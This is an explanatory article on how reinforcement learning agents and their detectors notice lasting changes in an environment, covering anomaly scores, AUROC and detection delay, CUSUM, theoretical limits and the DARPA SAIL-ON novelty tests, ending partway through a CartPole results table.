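# Testing whether an agent notices that its environment has changed

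## What it means for an agent to notice that its environment has changed

A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error with a reward for success, usually learns in one environment and then keeps working there. That environment may change while the agent runs, for example because a sensor drifts or somebody rewrites a rule. Often the agent receives no message about the change, and the only sign is that its observations stop matching what it has learned to expect. Change detection means detecting that mismatch and raising an alarm.

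*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a toolkit for altering the rules of simple grid worlds, gives a small example. An agent moves around a grid that contains a locked door, a yellow key and a blue key. The yellow key opens the door, so the agent learns to fetch it, unlock the door and walk to a green goal square. At some point the yellow key stops working and the blue key opens the door instead. The agent keeps fetching the yellow key because that used to work, and it can't open the door.

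Missing a change does no harm in a grid world, but the operator of a robot, or of an agent that handles money, would want to know about it. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) describes two responses: halt the agent and retrain it, or let it update its own behaviour as it runs. Both require detecting the change first. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that learned in cities and could hand control to a human or park itself when it meets rural roads or extreme weather. Watching only for a fall in reward is a poor way to detect a change. Zollicoffer and colleagues point out that when rewards are rare, the fall may show only after a long run of actions, when it may be too late to recover.

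### Two kinds of change

Researchers usually describe an agent with limited senses as acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) sets out a version in which the environment is in some state s at each step. The state covers everything relevant about the situation, such as where the agent is, what it is carrying and whether a door is open. When the agent takes an action a, the transition function T(s, a, s′) gives the probability that the environment moves to state s′. The agent does not see s′ directly. It receives an observation o, and the observation function O(s′, a, o) gives the probability of that observation when action a has led to state s′. The model also includes a reward function.

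The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Since two different states can look alike, a good policy has to draw on the history of actions and observations. Kaelbling and colleagues compress this history into a belief, which assigns a probability to each state the environment might be in. They also stress that every action both changes the world and brings in information. Their robot learns that it is in a dead end by driving forward and crashing. Likewise, an agent that never tries the yellow key again cannot learn that the key no longer opens the lock.

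The nominal environment, the one in which the agent learned, has a particular T and O. A dynamics change alters T. For example, turning the yellow key used to open the door but now does nothing. A sensory change alters O but not T, as when a faulty camera shows yellow objects as grey. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built both kinds of change into simulated control tasks. They changed the dynamics by altering gravity or simulating wind, and the sensory input by clamping some sensor readings to zero or multiplying them by a constant.

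Changes in an agent's sensing are easy to separate from changes in the environment's dynamics in theory, but harder to separate in a running system. A policy that acts on corrupted readings chooses different actions, so a purely sensory change can lead the agent to states it has never visited. Some events also change both sensing and dynamics at once. In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) mention a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice obscures the cameras and makes the road slippery.

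A novelty also differs from an anomaly in that it is a lasting change, whereas an anomaly is a one-off oddity after which the old T and O still hold. Detecting novelty therefore takes more than spotting odd observations. Suppose the nominal lock jams one time in ten. If the door stays shut once, the cause could be an ordinary jam or a changed lock, and only further attempts can show which.

### A confused vocabulary

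The literature does not use these words consistently. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) found that the fields in their title developed separately, share most of their ideas and use one another's names interchangeably. They do distinguish novelty detection, which assumes that all the training data are normal, from anomaly detection, which allows for a few abnormal examples among them. This distinction does not depend on how long a change lasts.

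Research on reinforcement learning has added its own terms. Nasvytis and colleagues use "sensory" and "semantic" anomalies for what Danesh and Fern call "sensor-injected" and "dynamics-injected" anomalies. They apply the word "anomaly" to disturbances that last until the end of the episode, so a permanently broken sensor can be called an anomaly in one paper and a novelty in another. They also object to an earlier definition by Haider and colleagues, which reserved "out-of-distribution" for changes to the dynamics and so left no name for detecting sensor faults.

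From here on, "novelty" means a lasting change in the environment's rules, objects or observations for which nothing in training prepared the agent, whatever a given paper calls it. "Sensory change" and "dynamics change" name its two kinds, and "anomaly" survives mainly in the fixed phrase "anomaly score". (Whether something is new to the world, to an observer or to the agent is a further question, which the designers of the SAIL-ON tests took up.)

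### From observations to an alarm

A detector needs an expectation to compare with its observations. If it had the nominal T and O, it could compute the probability p of each new observation given the history and use −ln p as its anomaly score, so that less likely observations score higher. With the lock that jams one time in ten, a door that opens scores about 0.1 and a door that stays shut scores about 2.3. With a lock that never jams, a door that stays shut has probability zero and an infinite score, so that one observation is enough to show that the environment has changed.

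Detectors rarely have access to T and O, so many rely on a world model, which learns to predict the next observation from the history and the action, or on a simpler predictor. Danesh and Fern train several models to forecast the agent's sensor readings from earlier ones, draw multiple forecasts from them, and use the average distance between the forecasts and the actual reading as the score. Other detectors measure how far the current readings are from those seen in training, without making a forecast. All of these detectors produce one score per step, a sequence that Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) write as z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on in *OOD-RL-Bench*.

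A detector raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Usually the operator runs the detector in the nominal environment and sets the threshold so that few scores there exceed it. Most of the detectors that Mittag and colleagues compare set the threshold at a high percentile of those scores, and one sets it at the highest score on held-out data. The alternative is to try thresholds until the detector does well on known examples of change. Zollicoffer and colleagues object to this because it assumes some knowledge of what is coming, and a novelty is supposed to be something nobody could prepare for.

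### Three measures, and how they come apart

In an invented ten-step episode, the environment changes at step 6, and the change is immediately visible. The last row of the table is for a method introduced later.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly score | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| Running sum S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 17 |

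AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen changed step scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here, the five changed and five unchanged steps make 25 pairs. The changed step scores higher in every pair except one, where changed step 6 scores 4 and unchanged step 4 scores 5. AUROC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96, which most papers would report as excellent.

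Now suppose scores in the nominal environment occasionally reached 8 during calibration, so the operator sets the threshold at 8. The alarm comes at step 10, the last step of the episode. The detection delay is four steps, counted from the step at which the environment changed (the onset).

AUROC doesn't measure this delay, because it ignores the order of the scores. If the 9 came at step 6 and the 4 at step 10, AUROC would still be 0.96, but the delay would drop to zero. AUROC also uses no threshold, so, as Nasvytis and colleagues remark, it gives no rule for when to raise an alarm. In a test on an altered version of the Atari game *Kangaroo*, Zollicoffer and colleagues measured an AUROC of at least 0.99 for Danesh and Fern's detector, yet its alarms missed the moment when the change first became visible by 94.2 steps on average.

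A lower threshold would shorten the delay but could cause false alarms. With the threshold at 4, the invented detector raises its alarm at step 4, before the environment changes. That is a false alarm on one of the five unchanged steps, or 20%. Counted by episode, the rate is 100%, because there is only one episode. A detector that errs independently on 1% of unchanged steps will raise at least one false alarm in more than 99% of 500-step episodes. The 1% target that Nasvytis and colleagues set is a share of episodes, so it is much stricter than 1% of steps. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) uses a third measure, one divided by the average time to an alarm when nothing changes.

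Detection delay means little without a false alarm rate. The same paper on video notes that in the extreme case where false alarms carry no penalty, the best rule is to declare a detection in the first frame.

Delay also depends on the step from which it is counted. Suppose the yellow key had stopped working at step 3, while the agent was still crossing the room, and the agent first tried the lock at step 6. The first observable moment, when the observations first differ from what the nominal environment would have produced, is still step 6. The alarm at step 10 is now seven steps late counted from onset and four steps late counted from the first observable moment. Mittag and colleagues count from onset and Zollicoffer and colleagues from the first observable moment, so their delays are not directly comparable. Labeling every step from onset as changed also lowers AUROC from 0.96 to 0.81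 with the same scores, because steps 3 to 5 now count as changed although the agent saw nothing unusual in them.

### Adding up the evidence

The threshold of 8 made the detector slow because it judged each step alone. The scores of 4, 6, 6 and 7 were each unremarkable, but four of them in a row were not. The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total:

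S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + score − reference)

The total, S, starts at zero. The reference is at or somewhat above the average score in the nominal environment, so ordinary steps lower the total and surprising ones raise it. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a long quiet stretch from driving the total so low that it hides a later change. S triggers an alarm when it passes its own threshold.

In the invented episode, the scores before the change average 2, so a reference of 3 leaves a margin of 1. The lone 5 at step 4 raises S to 2, and the next step returns it to 0. After the change, S rises to 1, then 4, then 7. With a threshold of 6, the alarm comes at step 8, two steps after onset instead of four. A single score of 8, the worst seen in calibration, would raise S from 0 to only 5 and trigger no alarm, but two in a row would trigger one.

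Mittag and colleagues include the margin in their formula, while Nasvytis and colleagues use the plain average as the reference. Without a margin, the total in an unchanged environment isn't pulled steadily back towards zero and tends to reach higher values the longer the episode runs. Nasvytis and colleagues allow for this by recording the highest total in each of a set of unchanged episodes and choosing a threshold that only the target share of those highest totals exceeds.

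*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) recounts that CUSUM gives the best possible trade-off between the time to a false alarm and the worst-case delay. This result is for the version that adds up log-likelihood ratios, which requires knowing how the data behave both before and after the change. Detectors for agents add up anomaly scores instead, because nobody knows in advance what the change will be, so the guarantee does not apply to them. CUSUM is also better suited to changes that show at every step. If the agent tries the lock once and then wanders for twenty ordinary steps, the total falls back toward zero before the next attempt. A badly chosen threshold can still make CUSUM slow, as with the detector that was so late in *Kangaroo*.

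### Two questions for every test

The first question to ask about any published result is what the agent could have observed. A late alarm may mean that the detector is poor, or that the agent's policy kept it away from the evidence for ninety steps. In some cases the changed environment produces the same observations with the same probabilities as before, so no detector can do better than chance. A small worked example shows this limit exactly. The answer depends on O, on the policy, and on whether the test's designers measured the delay from the onset of the change or from the first moment it could be observed.

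Comparisons between detection methods also need to be fair. A detector that reacts in three steps has not outperformed one that needs ten if it also raises false alarms in half of all unchanged episodes. The comparison is also unfair if researchers set one method's threshold using only unchanged runs but tune the other's on the same changes used in the test. The way missed changes are counted affects the results too. Nasvytis and colleagues record the maximum episode length as the detection time when no alarm comes, so an average of 100 steps in 200-step episodes could describe a detector that always takes 100 steps, or one that reacts instantly half the time and misses the change in the other half.

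## A worked example: how the available observations limit any detector

Suppose the lock that jams on one attempt in ten starts to jam on three in ten, and nothing else in the room changes. This case is simple enough that we can calculate how well the best possible detector could do with a given number of attempts.

### The limit for a fixed number of attempts

A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible history of actions and observations. Call the distribution over histories P in the nominal environment and Q in the changed one. A detector that runs for a fixed time can be described by the set A of histories that trigger its alarm. Its false alarm probability per observation period, a, is P(A), and its probability of detecting the change is Q(A).

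The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of histories. Since A is one such set, Q(A) − P(A) can't exceed this distance. Therefore

probability of detection ≤ a + TV(P, Q).

If P and Q are identical, the distance is zero, and the detector raises an alarm equally often whether or not anything has changed. A larger world model or a better score can't help, because the histories contain no information about the change.

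For a single attempt at the door, the distance is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. A detector that raises an alarm at any jam has a detection probability of 0.3 and a false alarm probability of 0.1, so the difference between them is exactly the limit. Over ten attempts, the distance grows to 0.59. Raising an alarm at two or more jams out of ten catches the change 85% of the time, with false alarms in 26% of unchanged runs. Waiting for three jams lowers false alarms to 7% and detections to 62%. Over 100 attempts, the distance is about 0.99, and counting jams almost always gives the right answer.

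The same arithmetic limits AUROC. A score that uses only the current attempt can at best rank jams above openings, which gives an AUROC of 0.60 for this change. If the agent tries the door once in 20 steps and the evaluation counts every step, the maximum falls to about 0.51. A reader who saw 0.51 in a results table would probably dismiss the detector, even though the change is easy to detect when the same observations are added up over enough attempts.

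### How long detection has to take

A deployed detector has no fixed stopping point. It runs until it raises an alarm, so the useful question is how long it must take after a change. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, put the problem in a form that statisticians still use. The operator sets a minimum average time γ to a false alarm when nothing changes, and then looks for the detector with the smallest average delay in the worst case. The worst case covers both the moment of the change and whatever the detector saw before it. As γ grows, the smallest achievable delay approaches

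ln γ / D(new ‖ old).

Lorden showed that CUSUM reaches this delay in the limit of large γ. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal, not only in the limit.

D(new ‖ old) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an outcome's probability after the change to its probability before, averaged over the outcomes that the changed environment produces. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula intuitively by noting that each observation after the change provides D nats of evidence on average, and the detector needs ln γ nats before it can raise an alarm.

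At the door, a jam is three times as probable with the new lock as with the old one, so it adds ln 3 = 1.10 nats of evidence for a change. An opening is slightly less probable with the new lock (0.7 rather than 0.9), so it subtracts 0.25 nats. After the change, the average attempt adds 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.154 nats. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 attempts, the detector needs ln 10,000 = 9.21 nats, which takes about 60 attempts (9.21 / 0.154). Before the change, the average attempt lowers the running total by 0.116 nats, so the total keeps returning to zero.

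Now suppose the agent learns about jams from a sensor that errs 20% of the time. The sensor reports a jam with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 before the change and 0.38 after it. The lock changes as much as in the previous case, but the divergence falls to about 0.035 nats and the delay rises to 267 attempts. The table adds two larger changes.

| Change | Nats per attempt | Attempts needed (formula, one false alarm per 10,000 attempts) |
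|---|---|---|
| Jams go from 10% to 30%, but the sensor errs 20% of the time | 0.035 | 267 |
| Jams go from 10% to 30% | 0.154 | 60 |
| Jams go from 10% to 50% | 0.511 | 18 |
| The door never opens again | 2.303 | 4 |

These figures are approximate. The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and at one per 10,000 attempts it overestimates the delay. A CUSUM with its threshold at 9.21 does take a little under 60 attempts on average, but its false alarms come more than 100,000 attempts apart, which is rarer than the operator requires. Lowering the threshold to about 6.5 raises the false alarm rate to the operator's limit and cuts the delay to about 40 attempts. The same adjustment reduces the 267 attempts to roughly 140. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a tutorial, shows a similar gap for a related rule that assumes some knowledge of when changes tend to come. With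 a false alarm probability of 12%, an approximation finer than the formula above predicted a delay of 10.3 steps, while simulations gave 6.9. With a probability of about six in a million, the prediction was 30.2 and the simulated delay 27.6. The formula is therefore better for comparing situations than for predicting a particular delay.

Evidence can arrive much faster than in the door example. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates that its signal for when a language model starts to hallucinate provides 3.5 nats of evidence per token (a word or part of a word). With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens.

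### The agent's actions set the pace

The delay so far counts only attempts to open a door, but an agent also takes other actions. The probability of a history is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the environment then produces the observation. If the policy reacts to a given history in the same way before and after the change, its factors cancel when the detector compares P with Q. The choice of action is then not evidence in itself, but it determines which evidence the agent collects and how often.

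If the agent tries the door once every 20 steps, the average step provides a twentieth of 0.154 nats. The 60 attempts then take 1,200 steps, and the 267 attempts with the faulty sensor take 5,340. If the agent never tries the door, the divergence is zero and the delay is infinite.

The allowed false alarm rate has to be in the same unit as the delay. For this agent, one false alarm per 10,000 attempts is one per 200,000 steps. If an operator accepts one per 10,000 steps, which is one per 500 attempts, the formula gives a delay of about 40 attempts, or 810 steps. This is a third shorter than before, though the detector has not improved.

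Multiplying by 20 works because each attempt is independent of the last, as Lorden's and Moustakides's results require. But most of what an agent observes depends on what it did and saw earlier. *Quickest Change Detection* describes an extension to dependent observations for the case where the probability of a change at each time is known. In this extension, the long-run average evidence per step replaces D, provided that the average converges to a fixed value. For an agent, that value depends on the situations its policy leads it into.

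Visibility can matter more than the number of attempts. If the old lock was always grey and the new one is red, one look at the door is enough, because a red lock had probability zero before the change and the divergence is therefore infinite. Real cameras make mistakes, though. If the camera misreads grey as red once in 1,000 looks, an alarm at the first red reading would break the limit of one false alarm per 10,000 looks, so the detector has to wait for a second red reading. That is still far quicker than 60 attempts. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) treats how observable a change is to the agent as a separate question from what changes and how the change unfolds. In this example, the red lock jams as often as a new grey one would, and only its colour makes it easy to detect.

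A change can also alter how the agent behaves without retraining, because the policy responds to what happens. An agent that keeps trying until the door opens makes an average of 1.11 attempts per visit with the old lock and 1.43 with the new one, so it collects evidence faster after the change. An agent that gives up on the door for good after two jams in a row makes about 14 attempts on average with the new lock. Those attempts supply about 2.2 of the 9.2 nats that the detector needs, and giving up, though sensible, stops the agent from collecting the rest.

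A change in the agent's behaviour can also cause a false alarm. If the detector counts jams per step instead of jams per attempt, and a new errand makes the agent use the door twice as often, jams per step double even though the lock has not changed. An agent that keeps learning after deployment causes this problem constantly. A detector can avoid it by judging each observation given the action that led to it, as a world model does.

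### What probing costs

An operator who worries about the lock can make the agent test it. Suppose the agent's work no longer takes it through the door, and each test is a five-step detour. Testing every 100 steps takes up 5% of the agent's time, and 60 attempts take 6,000 steps. Testing every 1,000 steps reduces that share to 0.5% but increases the delay to 60,000 steps.

The best interval between tests depends on how common changes are and how much damage they do. If a change comes every 100,000 steps on average, and an undetected change wastes half of the agent's time, the agent loses the least time by testing about every 130 steps. Testing then takes up about 4% of its time, and undetected changes waste about another 4%. The best interval grows with the square root of the time between changes, so if changes become four times as rare, the agent should test half as often. This calculation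 counts only lost time, so it leaves out other risks, such as the one a robot takes when it tests whether its brakes still hold.

### When nobody knows what the change will be

All these delays assume that the detector is given the new jam rate of 30%, which it needs to calculate how much evidence a jam provides. A CUSUM built for that rate can fail badly on other changes. If the true new rate is 15%, each attempt adds an average of −0.05 nats, and the running total keeps falling back to zero as it did before the change. The same happens for any new rate below about 19%, including when the lock stops jamming altogether. Changes larger than expected do less harm. If the new rate is 50%, this CUSUM takes about 22 attempts to detect the change, compared with 18 for one built for 50%.

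Partial knowledge is enough to get around this. If the operator knows only that the new lock jams at least 30% of the time, the detector can assume exactly 30%, the hardest rate to detect, and locks that jam more often will trigger an alarm sooner. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) proves that this strategy is optimal for the worst case when the possible distributions meet certain conditions, and it bounds the extra delay compared with a detector that knows the true distributions. If the operator instead suspects ten specific jam rates, it can run a CUSUM for each side by side and allow each CUSUM one false alarm per 100,000 attempts. By the formula, the delay for a change to 30% then rises from 60 attempts to 75. With 1,000 candidate rates, it rises to 105.

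If there is no restriction on what might change, detection can't be guaranteed. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) studied detectors that reduce each input to a single score and have perfect knowledge of the nominal distribution. They proved that unless the score preserves essentially all the information in the input, some changed distributions produce the same distribution of scores as the nominal one. The detector can do no better than random guessing against those changes.

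Their example for scores based on probability also applies to an agent. Suppose a lamp over the door shows one of four colours with equal probability, and after a change shows only red. A detector that scores observations by −ln p gives every colour 1.39, both before and after the change. Its AUROC is therefore exactly 0.5, and adding up the scores with CUSUM doesn't help. But each look after the change provides 1.39 nats of information, and a detector designed to check for a lamp stuck on red would need about seven looks. The first detector fails because of its score, whereas an agent that never tries the door has no evidence of a change to detect.

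A detector that counts colours would catch the stuck lamp, but it would miss a lamp that starts to run through its four colours in a fixed order, because the counts stay the same. Similarly, a detector that measures only how often a door jams can't distinguish a door that jams on exactly every tenth attempt from one that jams at random at the same rate. The detector's designer can add a check for any one of these patterns, but has to think of the pattern first.

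Zhang and colleagues also proved that when a changed environment can produce the same observations as the nominal one, a wrong model can detect the change better than a perfect one. For example, suppose the door's new lock jams only 2% of the time. A perfect model of the old lock gives higher scores to jams than to openings, but jams are now rarer, so its AUROC per attempt is 0.46, worse than chance. A model that wrongly treated jams as normal would give higher scores to openings and reach 0.54. A good detection score is therefore weak evidence that the world model is accurate.

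In the best-known failures with images, models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers. Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the models had estimated the training distribution badly. They don't think overlap of this kind explains it. Nobody would expect to draw a house number from a distribution of animals and vehicles. Learned world models can also estimate their training distribution badly, which would add to any limit that the observations impose.

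In practice, a detector has to learn the nominal distribution from examples. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies how this learning can fail, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the results to AUROC. Both papers define detection as learnable if some algorithm, given only nominal examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best detector in its class as the number of examples grows. The same algorithm must do this for every combination of nominal and novel data under consideration.

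If those combinations include everything, detection isn't learnable for any class of detectors worth considering, because of overlap, as with the two locks. Even without overlap, detection remains unlearnable if the detectors have limited capacity (a finite VC dimension) and can classify infinitely many different inputs as nominal. Any finite set of examples leaves gaps, and the examples can't show whether an input in a gap is a rare nominal one or a novelty.

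Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. If nominal and novel inputs never overlap and only finitely many inputs are possible, detection is learnable with a sufficiently flexible class of detectors. For standard fully connected networks without overlap, detection is learnable if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. If the number of possible nominal distributions is limited instead, detection is learnable under the error measure they call risk exactly when a single detector can come close to the best possible result on the nominal data and on every kind of novelty at once. They conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

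These theorems concern single inputs, but an agent receives a stream of them, which helps with overlap. One attempt at the door isn't enough to tell the two locks apart, but the results of 100 attempts hardly overlap between them. A stream doesn't remove the blind spots, because a whole history is also a single draw from a distribution over histories, and any score that condenses it loses information. Zollicoffer and colleagues cite both groups when they explain why novelty detection is hard. Their own method needs no tuned threshold, but that can't make a detector sensitive to every possible change.

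### Assumptions that make a change reachable

Unlike an image detector, a detector for agents must also assume that the agent gets to the place where the change shows. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) spell out what this requires in *DARLING*. Their method wraps around an ordinary learning algorithm and restarts it whenever a detector finds that rewards or transitions have changed. At regular intervals it runs a probing episode, in which the agent picks its actions uniformly at random. Samples from these episodes go only to the detector, so the detector's data always come from the same policy, however much the learner's behaviour drifts.

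For environments with finitely many states, DARLING keeps a separate record for every combination of state, action and step in the episode, and tests each record for a shift in its average. Its guarantee assumes that an agent taking random actions has at least some fixed probability p of being in any given state at any given step. With A possible actions, each probing episode then samples any given combination with probability at least p/A.

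Random probing can be very slow. Suppose p is 0.05, there are four actions, and one episode in 20 is a probing episode. Collecting 60 attempts at the door could take 60 × 4 / 0.05 = 4,800 probing episodes, or 96,000 episodes in all. A policy that walked straight to the door in every probing episode would need only 1,200 episodes in all, but it would have to know which door to watch.

When there are infinitely many states, the agent can't visit them all, so Gerogiannis and colleagues assume that rewards and transitions depend linearly on a known list of features. The agent then needs to sample only enough combinations of features to determine every parameter. They point out that if no such set of combinations exists, some changes can't be detected by any algorithm. For example, suppose the probability of a jam is 0.06 plus 0.02 for each kilogram the agent carries, and it changes to 0.02 plus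 0.04 per kilogram. An agent that always carries two kilograms sees a jam rate of 10% before and after the change. If it carried five kilograms, the rate would rise from 16% to 22%.

Changes must also be far enough apart. DARLING's detector isn't given the old jam rate, so it needs a period without changes to estimate that rate, and then time to detect the change before the next one arrives. The number of samples of one record needed in each period grows only logarithmically with the length of the run and the reliability required. Waiting for those samples takes most of the time. Gerogiannis and colleagues increase the frequency of probing in proportion to the square root of the number of restarts, which involves the same trade-off as the five-step detour.

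A detector with a mathematical guarantee may still be too slow to use in practice. MASTER, an earlier method, tests for changes indirectly, by checking whether the learner is doing worse than theory allows in an unchanged environment. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in their simplest experiments with finitely many states, MASTER would need more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector could raise an alarm. They also report an error in the proof of MASTER's performance guarantee and believe the error can't be fixed.

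DARLING earned more reward than its rivals in ten test environments where rewards or transitions changed abruptly. However, Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost none of these experiments met the assumptions about reachability and spacing. In the setting with the most frequent changes, one came every 76 episodes on average over a run of 50,000. For an environment with 100 states, four actions and 100 steps per episode, their formula would give an initial rate of about one probing episode in 260, so several changes would usually occur between probes. The experiments measured total reward, from which we can't tell how many changes the detector caught or how many of its restarts were false alarms.

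## Sealed tests: the SAIL-ON programme on open-world novelty

Researchers who test their own detector on a change they invented can unintentionally fit the detector to the change, or the change to the detector. In its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, complained that researchers were testing ad hoc methods on novelties they had created themselves. To prevent this, DARPA designed the programme so that some teams created the novelties and others built the detectors.

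Some teams wrote software that generates novelties, each for a single domain. Others built the agents, each of which had to work in several domains. The domains included Monopoly, Angry Birds, a version of Minecraft and CartPole, a standard control task in which a cart balances a pole. A government team checked the results and was to try the agents on a military problem. DARPA told the generator teams that their most important challenge was to keep the novelties hard for both the agents and their developers to predict. Work began in November 2019 and was due to continue until 2023, according to *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020), an article from USC Viterbi, an engineering school with a team in the programme.

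The agent-building teams didn't see the novelties in the test, but they knew the eight levels into which a working group had sorted novelties. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) lists these as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. The teams also saw a few sample novelties, according to *OpenMIND*, a presentation by one of the teams (Musliner, Pelican and colleagues).

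### One trial, step by step

A trial is a long series of episodes, such as 100 games of Monopoly or 200 days in a smart home. The agent starts each trial with its original training and no memory of earlier trials. It first works through unchanged episodes. The evaluators then introduce one novelty, at a time unknown to the agent, and keep it in place until the trial ends. The agent must report the novelty as soon as it detects it, and continue its task throughout. In some trials the evaluators introduce no novelty.

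DARPA's call also allowed for agents that might need evaluators to tell them that a change had occurred, what level of change to expect, or whether their guess was right, but it asked builders to keep such help to a minimum. If the evaluators announce the change, the trial tests only how well the agent adapts. An agent that keeps failing after an unannounced change may have missed it, or may have detected it and not known what to do.

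Holder, Eaves and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, used the silent condition with an extra incentive to report early. Their agent labels a resident's activities from sensor readings and starts to receive correct labels only after it reports a novelty, so delaying the report to be safe also delays its retraining.

### How one false alarm affects the score

A correctly detected trial (CDT) is one in which the agent reports novelty after onset and not before. The programme's main detection score is the share of such trials. The programme also measures the share of trials with a false alarm before onset and, for correctly detected trials only, the average number of episodes from onset to the alarm.

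A false alarm before the change fails the whole trial, whatever the agent does afterwards. Suppose an agent raises a false alarm in 1% of unchanged episodes, independently, and the change comes after 40 episodes. The agent reaches the change without a false alarm in only 67% of trials (0.99⁴⁰), so its CDT can't exceed 67%. To reach a CDT of 95%, it would need a false-alarm rate of no more than about one in 780 episodes.

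After onset, however, any alarm counts as correct, whatever caused it. If 160 episodes follow the change, an agent that ignores its observations and raises an alarm at random in 1% of episodes has an 80% chance of at least one alarm after the change, and its CDT is 53%. When Musliner and colleagues removed a "semi-random" detector from their Angry Birds agent, false alarms fell, but so did CDT. They explained that the evaluation contained so much novelty that false positives helped. Reports of CDT should therefore include the false alarm share, and preferably the result for an agent that guesses.

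### New to the world, to the senses or to the agent

A missed novelty is the agent's fault only if the agent could have observed it. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, built a theory around this distinction. Its perceptual operator does the job of the observation function O and covers the sensors and any processing outside the agent. The designers of a test choose a measure of how dissimilar two states are for the task, and a threshold. Three definitions follow:

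- A state is a *world novelty* if its dissimilarity from every state experienced so far exceeds the threshold.
- It is an *observation novelty* if the same holds after the perceptual operator has turned the states into observations.
- It is an *agent novelty* if the agent can't match the observation to any of its internal states, or assigns it to a state reserved for novel inputs.

The theory also names the combinations. An imperceptible novelty exists in the world but not in the observations, so no detector could find it. The theory's example is a change to a hidden second cart that never affects the visible one. An ignored novelty is present in the world or the observations, but the agent doesn't register it. A faux novelty appears in the observations but not in the world, as when a transmission glitch makes a familiar world look new.

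These labels depend on where the designers draw the line between the world and the sensors. If the sensors are part of the perceptual operator, a permanently dead sensor is a faux novelty. The smart-home tests still count dead sensors as real novelties, which makes sense if the people running the system want to know about them.

The theory also covers whether a novelty matters. Regret is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action. World regret uses full knowledge of the world, while observation regret uses only what the agent could observe. A *nuisance novelty* is one for which the two differ significantly. Suppose the cart changes colour, but the agent receives only positions and velocities. If the evaluators' score rewards detection, the agent loses points for missing a change that it couldn't see and that made no difference to balancing the pole. Holder and colleagues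 later use the term more loosely, for any novelty that doesn't affect task performance.

Novelties that don't affect an agent's performance are common even in simple tasks. Boult and colleagues simulated a CartPole agent that plans one step ahead using fixed beliefs about the physics. It performed just as well under a wide range of changes to gravity or to the force of a push, although its predictions of the next observation were wrong. A steady sideways force did make the pole fall sooner. A detector that monitored only the reward would have missed the change in gravity.

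A rival proposal, *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023), argues that this kind of definition depends on each agent's experience, so two agents with different histories can't face the same novelty. It instead defines novelty as the difference between two environments. This definition suits comparisons of detectors, because every detector needs to be given the same test.

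### The CartPole agent

*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) reports a sealed test in detail. The cart moves around a walled arena where flying balls can knock over its pole. An episode lasts up to 200 steps. A team at Washington State University designed the novelties and ran the test, while another team, mostly at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, built the agent without knowing what the novelties were.

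The agent tracks 64 quantities: 34 initial positions, 9 velocities, and 21 errors in its predictions of the next state. The builders ran 3,000 unchanged episodes and fitted a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values of each quantity. They chose the Weibull because extreme value theory shows that the maxima of large samples tend towards one of a few families of distributions, even when the data don't follow a bell curve. At each step, the agent computes how extreme each quantity is and adds up the results. It then compares the episode's scores with those of unchanged episodes and accumulates evidence across episodes, because single episodes proved too noisy.

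The test had 30 runs at each of three difficulty levels for four types of novelty. The agent never raised a false alarm before the novelty began.

| What changed | Runs detected | Average delay from onset | Runs in which the agent performed normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| The balls themselves, such as their number or size | 100% | 3.8 episodes | 93% |
| The balls' actions, such as aiming at the cart | 100% | 8.6 episodes | 46% |
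| Relations | 3% | – | 99% |
| Interactions | 1% | – | 98% |

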